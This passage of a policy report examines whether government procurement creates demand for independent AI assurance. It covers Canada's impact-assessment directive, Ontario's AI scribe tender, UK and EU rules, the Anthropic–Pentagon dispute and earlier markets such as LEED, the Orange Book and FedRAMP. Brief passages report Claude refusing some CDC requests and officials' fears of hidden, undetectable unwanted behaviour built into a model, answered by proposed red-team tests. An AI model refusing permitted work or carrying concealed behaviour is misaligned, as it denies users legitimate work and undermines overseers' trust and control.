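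Sections 1512 and 1533 direct the department to write policies and assess its own systems, so they give the company no direct duties. Section 1513 is meant to bind vendors eventually, but there is no sign yet of a final rule. The testing manual and the software instruction direct Army staff to collect evidence, and the staff can pass some of that work to the vendor through the contract.

If the contract doesn't cover testing, the Army can still arrange its own tests, but it may have to negotiate for the access and documents it needs. An assurance firm looking for defense work today would therefore do better to approach program offices with testing budgets than to wait for vendors to need help with a department-wide AI rule.

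## Requirements set by other governments

Purchasing rules in Canada, Britain and the European Union rarely require anyone to hire an independent testing firm. Canada comes closest, since its federal departments must get an expert review before they launch certain systems, but the expert can be a professor or a civil servant.

| Design | What someone has to show | Who checks | If the system falls short | Outside firm required? |
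|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive on automated decisions | Impact assessment, bias testing and, from level 2, a peer review | Department and its reviewers | Department responds to the findings; the government can penalize departments that break the rules | No |
| Ontario's tender for AI note-taking | Security documents, or a date for supplying them, and sample notes | Provincial purchasing agency and medical evaluators | Lower score | No |
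| NHS England's guidance on AI note-taking | Registration as a medical device | Mostly the maker | Hospitals and doctors should not use it | No |
| UK general purchasing guidance | Whatever the buyer asks for | Buyer | Depends on the contract | No |
| EU model clauses | Compliance with terms based on the AI Act | Buyer | Depends on the contract | No |
| EU AI Act's high-risk rules, mostly from December 2027 | Compliance with the Act | Mostly the vendor | Fines or removal from the market | Only for some biometric systems |

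### Canada's impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments whether they buy or build a system. It covers any system in production that makes an administrative decision about a client or helps an official make one, so OPM's argument about human review of hiring tools wouldn't exempt a system in Canada.

Canadian federal departments score their own systems using the government's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. The score puts each system at one of four levels, from little or no impact (up to 25% of the maximum) to very high impact (above 75%). Departments must complete the questionnaire during design and again before launch, and publish the final results.

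A department that earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk can deduct 15% from its risk score. For example, a system that scores 48 out of 169 (28%) would be at level 2 and need a peer review. The deduction would lower its score to 40.8 (24%), which is level 1, where no review is needed. The deduction rewards departments for work such as checking data quality and keeping audit trails, but it can also remove the one step that might have brought in an outside assessor.

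Staff using the tool are told to select the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. On questions about risk, a department can therefore get a lower impact level by knowing less about the product it is buying. Peer reviewers are supposed to catch such errors, since their first job is to check the questionnaire. But a system wrongly rated level 1 doesn't get a peer reviewer, so the central officials who oversee the directive would have to notice the mistake.

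### What the peer reviewers do

According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, departments need at least one expert to review a system at impact level 2 or 3, and at least two at level 4. The experts can come from government, universities, civil society groups or private firms. They normally need five years of relevant experience and must be able to get a security clearance. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for a review.

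The review is closer to an audit of documents than to a test. Reviewers look at the department's evidence on matters such as bias, security and model performance, and they should have access to the model where possible, but they don't have to reproduce the results. For example, if a vendor tested a benefits system with poor data, a good reviewer might spot the problem in the paperwork but wouldn't necessarily rerun the test.

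Reviewers can't block a launch, either. The department responds in writing to their findings and can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason. A senior official considers the report and the response before the launch. The department must also publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into use. This gives officials some reason to fix an embarrassing flaw and lets other buyers see the findings without paying for their own review.

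The guide may also discourage departments from hiring firms. It lists payment for a review as a possible conflict of interest and advises that any payment go to the reviewer's institution where possible. This is easy to arrange with a university, but an assurance firm sells reviews as its business, so the department has to document and manage the conflict.

The directive's 2023 text has stronger terms on access. A department that licenses proprietary software must keep the government's right to test it when an audit, investigation or court case requires testing, and the government can authorize outsiders to do it. The text also requires the head of the department to approve level 3 systems and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, to approve level 4 systems. Penalties for breaking the directive apply to departments and their staff, and they extend to a vendor only if the department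 puts matching terms in the contract.

### Counting Canada's assessments

Compliance started slowly. In February 2021, nearly two years after the directive took effect, departments had submitted only one impact assessment, and it came from the Treasury Board itself, according to Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government*. The defense department had skipped an assessment. The number of published assessments had reached 22 by August 2024, according to the World Privacy Forum (2024).

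The Canadian government appears to use far more AI than that. *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, an article by researchers in The Conversation, cites a register of 303 AI applications in Canadian government agencies. The federal government's own register, published in November 2025, lists over 400 systems from 42 institutions (Government of Canada, *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government*, 2025).

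The directive doesn't cover many of the 400 systems, so dividing 22 by 400 to get about 5% understates how well departments have complied. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyzed all 409 systems in the federal register and found that only 39%, or about 160, were in production. The directive doesn't cover systems that are still in testing. The paper also found that 86% of the systems were for internal use, and many of these, such as tools for searching documents, have nothing to do with decisions about clients.

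But a system used internally can still be in scope. One tool in the register highlights "essential details" for officers who review applications to hire temporary foreign workers. Another identifies areas of concern in security screening. Both seem to help officials make decisions about particular people or employers. To calculate a compliance rate, someone would have to identify the systems like these in the register that are in production and look for an assessment of each one. Das and colleagues studied how the register describes AI and did not attempt this.

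The register could make the job easier. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, Teresa Scassa suggested linking each system to its impact assessment. Scassa noted that the assessments are meant to be available on the government's open data portal "and some are". Das and colleagues also found that only 42 of more than 200 departments and agencies appear in the register, so it may be missing systems too.

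Even full compliance might not support much of an industry. If all 22 systems had needed a peer review and departments had paid a firm $100,000 for each, a hypothetical but fairly generous price for a review of documents, the total would have been $2.2 million over about five years. Vendors built only 38% of the systems in the register, so purchasing terms aimed at vendors would also not cover many that departments built themselves.

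Demand may have risen since then. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposed framework for managing AI risk in Canada, reports that the government reviewed the directive in 2024 and 2025 and that existing systems had until June 24, 2026, to comply. A new count of published assessments would show whether that deadline had more effect than the earlier ones.

### Ontario's tender for AI scribes

A tender in Ontario shows how a buyer can ask for outside evidence and still create little demand for it. Supply Ontario, the provincial purchasing agency, wanted to approve vendors of "AI scribes", which record conversations between doctors and patients and turn them into medical notes. Health-care providers could buy from the approved list but didn't have to.

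Bidders had to supply security documents, such as reports from external auditors, or say when they could provide them. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found that 11 of the 20 approved vendors submitted no third-party audit report or certification. Supply Ontario mostly relied on the vendors' declarations that they had the necessary documents. All of the vendors made this declaration, so some of the 11 may have paid for an audit without submitting the report.

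The scoring explains why a vendor might not have obtained an audit report. Bidders needed 371 of 530 points, and the average approved vendor scored 405, a margin of 34 points. The main type of audit report was worth only 20. Having a presence in Ontario was worth 159 points, compared with 20 for the accuracy of the medical notes and 10 for bias controls.

None of these criteria had a minimum score, so a bidder could have scored zero on security, accuracy and bias controls and still reached 437 points, well over the score needed for approval.

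Supply Ontario tested the products by giving vendors two simulated conversations and having medical professionals evaluate the notes. Twelve of the 20 approved systems recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine made up information, such as a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests. The testing found these problems, but vendors lost so few points for them that they had little commercial reason to fix them.

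The test itself also had a weakness, because vendors generated the notes on their own premises. They signed a statement that they hadn't edited the notes, but a vendor could have run the recording ten times and sent in the best result.

The Auditor General recommended minimum scores, live demonstrations, evidence of bias testing and annual third-party reports from every approved scribe vendor. Supply Ontario agreed with four of the Auditor General's five recommendations and partially agreed with the other. Annual reports would give outside auditors up to 20 repeat customers, perhaps 11 of them new. But the standard reports cover information security, and Supply Ontario's evaluators hadn't checked whether the ones they received also covered AI risks. A vendor could therefore pass an audit even if its scribe records the wrong drugs.

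Ontario had a similar problem with a facial recognition system for verifying people's identity online. In a 2022 report, the vendor called its test group of 214 people "too small." Provincial rules call for testing on representative data, but the ministry buying the system didn't address the problem. If the ministry had asked, an independent tester could have recruited a larger and more diverse group.

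### Britain's plan for an assurance profession

The Auditor General of Ontario contrasted the province's approach with England's. In April 2025, NHS England told hospitals and doctors to use only AI scribes registered with the medical regulator as Class I medical devices. Vendors must also meet clinical requirements meant to establish accuracy. This is stricter than awarding a few points in a tender, because an unregistered product should not be used at all. But Class I is the lowest-risk category, and makers of most Class I devices declare their own compliance, so a scribe company may hire a specialist to prepare its evidence but usually doesn't need approval from an outside body.

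British guidance on buying AI in general is lighter. The Cabinet Office offers departments optional questions to find out whether bidders use AI. Central departments also must publish records about certain algorithmic tools, but they write the records themselves. A department can require an independent audit, much as a US agency can.

The UK government has put more effort into the supply of assessors. In September 2025, DSIT published a roadmap for third-party AI assurance. The department planned to bring together professional bodies and standards organizations to develop a voluntary code of ethics and set out the skills assessors need, which could lead to professional certification. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

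A recognized qualification could help buyers, such as a hospital that wants to check an AI scribe, tell competent assessors from bad ones, which is hard to do now. It would also make a future audit requirement more practical, because a government can't sensibly demand thousands of audits when few people are qualified to do them. But people may pay for a qualification and then find few customers, since the roadmap doesn't require departments or their vendors to hire assessors. The fund provides grants for developing assurance methods, which doesn't create demand from buyers.

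### Europe's model clauses and the delayed AI Act

The EU has model contract clauses for AI purchases, but public bodies have no legal duty to use them, as IAPP's *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement* notes. A group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published the clauses in September 2023 and updated them in March 2025. The Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* offers a full version for high-risk AI, a lighter one for other systems, and a commentary. The disclaimer in the Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) calls the text a working document that does not represent the Commission's official position.

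The update to the EU model clauses did little to help buyers use them. In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, Sanchez-Graells says that the update mainly tightened references to the AI Act and that the commentary offers little help with fitting the clauses into the rest of a contract. A purchasing officer in a small town would still need a good lawyer and probably someone who understands AI testing.

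The choice between the two versions affects demand. Before the AI Act was final, Sanchez-Graells expected most public purchases of AI to fall under the light version. If vendors could assess for themselves whether a use was high-risk, they might also play down the risk to avoid the stricter terms. Canada's questionnaire creates a similar temptation for the buyer, who does the scoring.

The full version is based on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which include risk management, data governance and human oversight. Those rules were due to apply from August 2026 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and access to public benefits, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). The rules for AI built into regulated products will follow in August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline,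 updated this October, also gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

The EU delayed these obligations more than it weakened them. Duties to tell people when they are dealing with AI took effect on schedule in August 2026, and Mills says the main high-risk obligations are unchanged. Raposo (2026) thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are "more cosmetic than real" and mostly gave the EU more time.

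The EU's postponement of its rules is still a serious problem for assurance firms. A vendor that had planned to pay for testing in early 2026 could reasonably wait until 2027, and a small testing company might not survive the delay. Vendors may also hold off in case the EU postpones the rules again.

Once the rules apply, they will create limited demand for outside assessors because the Act lets vendors assess their own compliance for most Annex III uses. A company selling software that ranks job applicants, for example, can do the whole assessment with its own staff. The main exception is biometrics, such as facial recognition, where a vendor needs an outside body if it hasn't fully applied the official technical standards.

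Public buyers can impose requirements before the Act does. A city that buys a benefit-fraud detection system this winter can put the full clauses in its contract and make the vendor meet most of the high-risk terms a year before the law does. It can also call for an independent test, which the law won't require for that system even in 2027. The city would have to persuade the vendor to accept these terms and would probably pay a higher price.

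## Who has the bargaining power, the government or the AI company

A vendor accepts a testing requirement if the government's business is worth more to it than the cost of complying. Federal sales are now such a small part of the largest AI developers' revenue that an agency gains little influence by threatening to buy less. But the government can also hurt a company in ways that go far beyond its own purchases, and in 2026 it used some of them to oppose a vendor's safety terms.

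### The government as a customer

In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google and xAI agreements worth up to $200 million each, like the one it had given OpenAI a month earlier. Anthropic's was for two years, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), a Northern District of California ruling in the company's later lawsuit against the Pentagon.

Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $68 billion a year at that rate, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. If the Pentagon spent the whole ceiling in one year, it would provide about 0.3% of that annual revenue. Actual spending may be far lower. Nine months into OpenAI's agreement, the Pentagon had obligated about $2 million, which is equal to roughly 0.003% of Anthropic's annual revenue.

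Anthropic also had government business outside the agreement. In March 2026 its executives told a court that they expected more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue from the public sector that year, according to The Standard's *Anthropic executives say Pentagon blacklisting could hit billions in sales harm reputation*. They predicted that the dispute would cost the company more than $150 million a year in existing and expected Pentagon contracts. The $500 million is about 0.7% of annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, or about 1.1% at the second-quarter rate.

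Some private customers matter much more to an AI company than a federal agency does. Sacra, an investor research site, reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, an average of 5% each. One of them could probably get Anthropic to agree to a special test more easily than an agency could.

The ceiling matters even less to Google, whose parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of $350 billion in 2024. It would matter much more to a specialist contractor. Palantir, which sells data analysis software, got 42% of its $2.9 billion in 2024 revenue from the US government. A company like that can't easily give up federal contracts to avoid a testing requirement, but it often builds its products on other companies' models and may not be able to make those developers cooperate with the testing.

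Total federal spending on AI is hard to measure because agencies often buy AI as part of larger systems. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy in fiscal 2026, but most of that was for drones and other uncrewed vehicles. Even if the whole sum had gone to Anthropic, it would have been about a fifth of the company's annualized third-quarter revenue.

### Deals for a dollar

The leading developers have been willing to give up even the small amount that agencies would normally pay. In August 2025, under GSA's OneGov program, OpenAI offered ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Anthropic offered Claude for $1, and Google offered Gemini for Government for $0.47 per agency.

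These prices only make sense as an investment in later sales. Once thousands of an agency's employees use a chatbot every day, the agency will find it hard to stop using it when the vendor raises the price. The vendor can also tell other customers that the government uses its product.

An agency that pays a token price has almost no room to demand expensive testing. If assurance cost 3% of a $1 contract, the budget for it would be three cents. The vendor would lose money on any new test and would have to justify the loss by its hopes for future business. Vendors will readily hand over system cards they have already written, but an agency that asks for a $300,000 audit is asking the vendor to pay for nearly all of it.

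However, the agency could spend some of the money it has saved on its own tests. If it has 10,000 employees and would otherwise pay $30 a month for each, the discount saves it $3.6 million in the first year, and a $500,000 evaluation would use about 14% of that. It could run the same evaluation on all three chatbots and know before renewal whether a cheaper one would meet its needs. Good tests would improve the agency's bargaining position as well as its safety.

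An agency that accepts the $1 offer without testing terms may have to negotiate a year later with a vendor that knows how hard it would be for the agency to leave. Small vendors may also be unable to match that price, which could leave the agency with fewer alternatives.

### Influence beyond the price

The government can offer a vendor prestige and access to work that it can't get elsewhere. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting for a Top Secret facility clearance, which let it support classified projects. A bank can't easily judge an AI company's security, so the Pentagon's approval of the company may reassure it.

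Classified work can also grow quickly. Anthropic's annual recurring revenue from the public sector quadrupled between December 2025 and January 2026, and the company projected multiple billions of dollars within five years. A vendor that expects this growth may accept terms that its current sales don't justify.

The government has even more influence over contractors. If the Pentagon bars a developer from its supply chain, companies that sell to the Pentagon have a reason to drop that developer's models from their products. Some may also drop them from their commercial work to avoid maintaining two systems or upsetting a major customer.

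Anthropic's executives described losses of this kind in the March filings. One partner switched to a rival's model for a Food and Drug Administration project, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected revenue. Talks worth about $180 million with financial institutions were in trouble, and a financial technology company halved its $10 million contract. The executives thought the government's actions could reduce 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". If that means at least $2 billion, the possible loss was more than 13 times the Pentagon business at risk.

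Anthropic gave those estimates while asking a court for emergency help, and its revenue later grew very quickly. But a court order blocked some of the government's measures from late March, so the later growth doesn't show that the threat was empty. Anthropic still warned investors in October that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protections, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

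The government has powers unrelated to purchasing, so a vendor negotiating with one department has to consider what the others might do. In June, Anthropic took its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline after the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them, according to Fortune (2026).

### The dispute over Claude

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic relaxed its usage policy for them to allow work such as offensive cyber operations, but it still banned using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These bans were only written terms, because Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the limits with software.

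In the fall of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of the restrictions but wouldn't give up the two bans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then extended the demand to other vendors by ordering the department, in his January 9 memo, to put "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services.

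Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. Hegseth said that if it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. The threats are hard to reconcile, because together they imply that the company is both a danger to national security and essential to it.

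Amodei refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon reached a deal with OpenAI the same day.

Among civilian agencies, GSA quickly suspended Anthropic's models on its USAi chat platform, and VA and the Treasury soon cut off access too. An agency that had spent months testing Claude for an ordinary office task would have had to start again with another model, whatever the tests had shown.

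The Pentagon made its formal designation on March 3. The next morning, Emil Michael, the under secretary whose memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic sued on March 9.

### The arguments on each side

Anthropic said in a public statement that it set its two limits because today's models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and because mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Amodei also told the Pentagon that a promise to obey the law would not be enough, since existing law wasn't written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

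Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic argued that the Pentagon could use ordinary contracting powers to end the relationship, and that Congress had meant the supply-chain law to be used against saboteurs. Amodei had offered to help move the Pentagon to another vendor. Anthropic also offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost during the transition, which suggests that neither side was mainly fighting over money.

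The government argued that elected leaders and the military should decide how to fight within the law. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that operational control belongs to the president and the department, Fox News reported in *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. This is a strong argument about public accountability, because a company's executives aren't elected. If every supplier added its own limits, a commander could also have trouble knowing which tools would be available in an emergency.

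Officials also worried about the model itself. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. He said the company had suggested in December that the Pentagon call it in real time to ask for exceptions to its limits. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation.

The evidence for some of these concerns was weak. The government later conceded that Anthropic had no backdoor into deployed models, and Amodei had confirmed before the designation that the company did not object to the operation. Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, but the agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency on a fix.

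The remaining risk was that Anthropic might build unwanted behavior into a model before delivering it. Every developer poses this risk, because nobody can yet detect such behavior by inspecting a model's weights. The Pentagon and its cloud providers already tested each new Claude model before approving it. They could also have paid an outside red team to give Claude thousands of realistic military tasks and look for unexpected refusals. This would have reduced the risk without eliminating it, because tests can miss behavior that appears only in rare conditions.

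### Two rulings under two laws

The Pentagon had acted under two supply-chain laws, and Anthropic had to challenge those actions in different courts. On March 26 the California court temporarily blocked the measures challenged there. On April 8 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation under the other law. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage military AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

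The final rulings conflicted too. The table compares the August decision with the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit appeals court, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain law | Defense purchasing law, first passed in 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
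| Evidence of risk | Anthropic couldn't access or change deployed models | Claude's restrictions had already blocked some government tasks |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Notice to the company | Inadequate | Prompt, with a fair chance to respond |
| Result | Anthropic won on most claims | Exclusion upheld, 2–1 |

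The difference in wording explains part of the conflict, because it is much easier to show that "any person" might manipulate a product than to show that an American company is an adversary. But the judges also disagreed about the facts, particularly about whether the Pentagon was reacting to Anthropic's contract terms or to its public statements.

The California ruling rejected the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The D.C. ruling let the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own information systems, including when a contractor supplies it. A contractor therefore can't safely build Claude into a Pentagon system, but it doesn't necessarily have to stop using Claude elsewhere.

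Government lawyers in the California case had already accepted that the designation was narrower than Hegseth announced. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said it didn't stop contractors from using Claude for other customers or, under a general license, to write software for the Pentagon. These concessions concerned only the designation under the older law. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argues in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the September ruling leaves contractors with more uncertainty.

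On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that the Pentagon had skipped the advance notice Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request appeared to still be pending in late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case because it reversed rulings favoring the executive branch in three earlier cases, but that is a small sample, and full-court rehearings are rare.

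### Purchasing power against safety terms

In this case the government used its power as a buyer to demand fewer restrictions, whereas advocates of purchasing requirements usually expect it to demand more safety than vendors would otherwise provide. The government can use contract terms to require a red-teaming report, but also to make a vendor drop a limit on autonomous weapons. GSA's clause for language models likewise overrides vendors' policies that conflict with it.

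Usage limits are different from assurance, though. A vendor's ban on autonomous weapons doesn't show whether its model is reliable, and an agency could reject the ban and still insist on thorough tests. Rejecting it might even increase demand for testing, because the Pentagon would have to find out for itself whether the model can handle a dangerous use that the vendor no longer rules out. After the cuts to its operational testing office, it would have fewer testers for this work.

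The dispute could also make vendors less candid. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic's limits were based partly on how its models behaved in training and testing. If a company can lose its government business after saying publicly that its model isn't ready for something, other companies have a reason to keep quiet about similar weaknesses or avoid testing for them. Trade groups told the California court that their members feared similar treatment, and 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's actions could discourage professional debate about AI risks.

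A contract could handle such a disagreement by having the vendor allow a restricted use once the model meets an agreed standard in tests run by the Pentagon or an outside firm. For autonomous weapons, the two sides might agree on a maximum rate of mistaken targets under specified conditions. This would work less well for mass surveillance, because Anthropic's objection there was mostly about rights, and a very accurate surveillance system could be worse.

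A developer with an unusually capable model also has bargaining power, even against a customer that has officially banned it. It is unclear how much the government gained by threatening to exclude Anthropic. The company kept its two limits, and the Pentagon lost access to a model that Hegseth had credited with "exquisite capabilities". By April, the National Security Agency and NASA had reportedly begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model, and White House officials were discussing further work with the company.

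The threat of exclusion is even less useful for routine assurance. A contracting officer who wants two more weeks to test a chatbot can't credibly threaten to blacklist its developer. The officer can choose a rival or delay the purchase, but these options work only if a rival will accept the testing terms. The government would have more influence if many agencies asked for the same test through a shared contract, since a developer that refused would risk losing all their business.

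## What earlier purchasing requirements did to assurance markets

Purchasing rules have created paying customers for assurance before. In California, rules that covered only public buildings also led private developers to seek green certification. Computer security requirements have a weaker record, because the government often failed to enforce them or withdrew them just as suppliers were preparing to comply.

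### Green buildings in California

The strongest causal evidence comes from *Government Green Procurement Spillovers* (Simcoe and Toffel, 2014), which covers 735 California cities from 2001 to 2008. During that period, some cities began requiring their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a certification scheme run by the nonprofit US Green Building Council. These rules did not require private developers to use LEED. Developers who use it earn points for measures ranging from installing bike racks to cleaning up polluted land, and a building with enough points is certified. Architects, contractors and other professionals can become accredited in LEED by passing an exam.

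Cities that adopted these rules were larger, richer and greener than the rest, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. Simcoe and Toffel grouped the cities by population and by the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough sign of residents' environmental tastes, and compared cities with and without a rule within each group. The matched sample had 26 cities with a rule and 180 without. The two sets also had similar incomes, education levels and numbers of solar projects, although the researchers hadn't matched on those.

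For each year that a rule had been in place, private developers registered 2.1 more buildings for LEED than developers in the matched cities did. That is about 30% of the average city's total of 7.4 for the whole period. The rules added 0.56 government registrations a year, so the private response was almost four times the direct effect.

Cities with a rule also gained about nine more accredited professionals a year than their matches, though this estimate is less certain. In neighboring cities that had no rule, private registrations were about 12% higher and accreditations about 10% higher than in those cities' own matches. The neighbors are a useful check because a city with a green policy might also give green buildings faster permits, which wouldn't explain growth in the next city.

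Simcoe and Toffel think the rules for public buildings helped solve a coordination problem. Architects might not train in LEED until they have customers for it, and developers might not plan LEED buildings until they can find trained architects. Public projects give architects their first LEED customers. The effect then spreads to private developers through these trained architects, whereas a vendor's safety fix spreads to other buyers through the product itself.

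The study tested other explanations. The rules had no more effect in cities with greener residents, which suggests that they did not work mainly by making people aware of LEED. The effect was also no weaker in large cities, where competition was already strong, so it probably did not come simply from existing suppliers cutting their prices. The study also used rules in cities 25 to 50 miles away to isolate the effect of having more trained professionals nearby, and found that it increased private registrations. In the other direction, each private registration led to about three more accredited professionals in the same city.

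The results are weaker in a comparison of the same cities before and after adoption. The increase in cities with rules was no longer statistically significant, though the increase in their neighbors was. Accreditations in those neighbors had also been growing unusually fast before the rules began, perhaps because public debate gave professionals early warning.

The effect would probably be smaller for AI than for construction. Governments accounted for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction, but they provide only a tiny share of the leading AI developers' revenue. Simcoe and Toffel advise caution about markets where the government buys little. LEED certification could also pay for itself, since the extra design work and paperwork cost about $30,000 for a typical project and several studies found that certified buildings rented for 3–5% more. An AI company has the same incentive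 only if a test report helps it win customers or raise its price.

### The Orange Book and "C2 by '92"

Computer security offers a closer parallel, because the government tried to create a market for tested software. The National Computer Security Center, part of the National Security Agency, published criteria for secure systems in 1983, and they became a Defense Department standard in 1985 (Chokhani, 1992). The document, called the Orange Book after its cover, had seven classes, from D, for minimal protection, to A1, which required mathematical verification of the design. Class C2, toward the lower end, required individual logins, control over who could open which files, and a record of what users did.

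O'Reilly's *The Orange Book, FIPS PUBS, and the Common Criteria* points out that a standard quickly becomes important when the government that writes it is also one of the largest customers for products that meet it. A 1987 federal policy gave agencies five years to bring shared systems with sensitive information up to C2 protection. The policy became known as "C2 by '92", and it gave vendors several years to prepare for a published standard.

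Government evaluations were slow and costly for commercial vendors, according to *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015). Windows NT 4.0, released in 1996, didn't get its C2 rating until December 1999 (Webster, 1999, *NT scales C2 security heights*). That was seven years after the C2 deadline and about two months before Microsoft released Windows 2000. An agency that insisted on a rated version would have waited more than three years for software that was about to become outdated.

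Agencies had little patience for this when cheap commercial products were improving every year. They could get waivers or buy a product that had C2 features but no completed evaluation. Vendors that had spent heavily on an evaluation then had to compete with vendors that hadn't, which gave others less reason to start one.

The criteria also became outdated as offices connected their computers to networks. The criteria's classes were meant for standalone machines, according to Schaefer in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* In *Novell's Approach To Red Book Evaluation* (1996), Lee wrote that Microsoft's rated systems lost their trusted status once they were on a network. Lee worked for Novell, a competitor, but the complaint was serious because a rating is of limited use if it covers a setup that few customers want. An AI developer's tests can have the same weakness when agencies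 configure the model differently from how the developer tested it.

The Common Criteria, an international standard, replaced the Orange Book around the end of the 1990s. Rothke reports in *The Orange Book Is Dead, Long Live the Common Criteria?* that security specialists held a wake for the old standard at a conference, although some thought it had been lifeless from the start. Under the new system, vendors pay licensed commercial laboratories to evaluate their products, so the requirement supports a testing industry. Participating countries recognize many of each other's certificates, so a vendor can use one evaluation in several markets.

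The Common Criteria also separates a product's security claims from how thoroughly a laboratory checks them, so the standard can cover both firewalls and operating systems. However, a vendor can get a certificate for a narrow set of claims, and a customer who doesn't read them may assume the laboratory checked everything.

A three-year evaluation like the one for Windows NT 4.0 would be useless for AI models, and even a fast laboratory would have to decide which updates require a new evaluation.

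### Cloud authorization

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services that handle government data. A provider usually hires an accredited assessor, and agencies can reuse the resulting evidence. The assessor gets a paying client even if no agency has a testing budget, and the provider can spread the cost over many federal customers.

FedRAMP reported that it completed a record 144 authorizations in fiscal 2025 and eliminated its backlog. By July it had already completed more than twice as many as in the whole previous year, according to GSA (2025). Assessors' business probably grew much less. By the end of July, providers had submitted 69 packages through the standard process, only slightly more than the previous full-year record of 67, according to FedRAMP (2025). It had also received 45 reports on whether providers were ready for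 a full assessment, up from a previous record of 31. Much of the jump in authorizations therefore came from the government working through packages faster.

FedRAMP is replacing long written descriptions of security controls with evidence that software can check continuously. The new process, called 20x, also lets a provider apply without an agency sponsor. The first pilot drew 26 submissions, and FedRAMP initially authorized 12 of them. Software for managing risk and compliance was the largest category, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, so some of the companies that sell compliance tools were among the first to go through 20x.

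The new rules become mandatory on January 1, 2027, according to Knox Systems' *FedRAMP News 2026* (2026). Secureframe's *FedRAMP 20x* (2026) reports that on October 29 the AI company Perplexity received the first certification under the full rules for Class C, one of four new classes. The certification covers the security of Perplexity's enterprise service and developer platform, not the accuracy of their answers.

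Automation could move money from assessors to makers of monitoring software, although someone still has to check that the software measures the right things. In the second pilot, assessors reviewed the code behind the automated checks. They valued working closely with providers, but FedRAMP found that they were unsure how deeply to test. AI testers would have the same difficulty if a contract asked for red-teaming without specifying how many attacks to try or how skilled the attackers should be.

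None of the providers in the first pilot wanted to reuse their existing assessments from other frameworks, such as SOC 2, a common commercial security audit. A provider may therefore still pay for a separate audit for its private customers, which adds to assessors' income but frustrates providers. Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* reports that FedRAMP has proposed collecting data on assessment costs. The data could show whether 20x makes assessments cheaper.

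### Defense contractor cybersecurity

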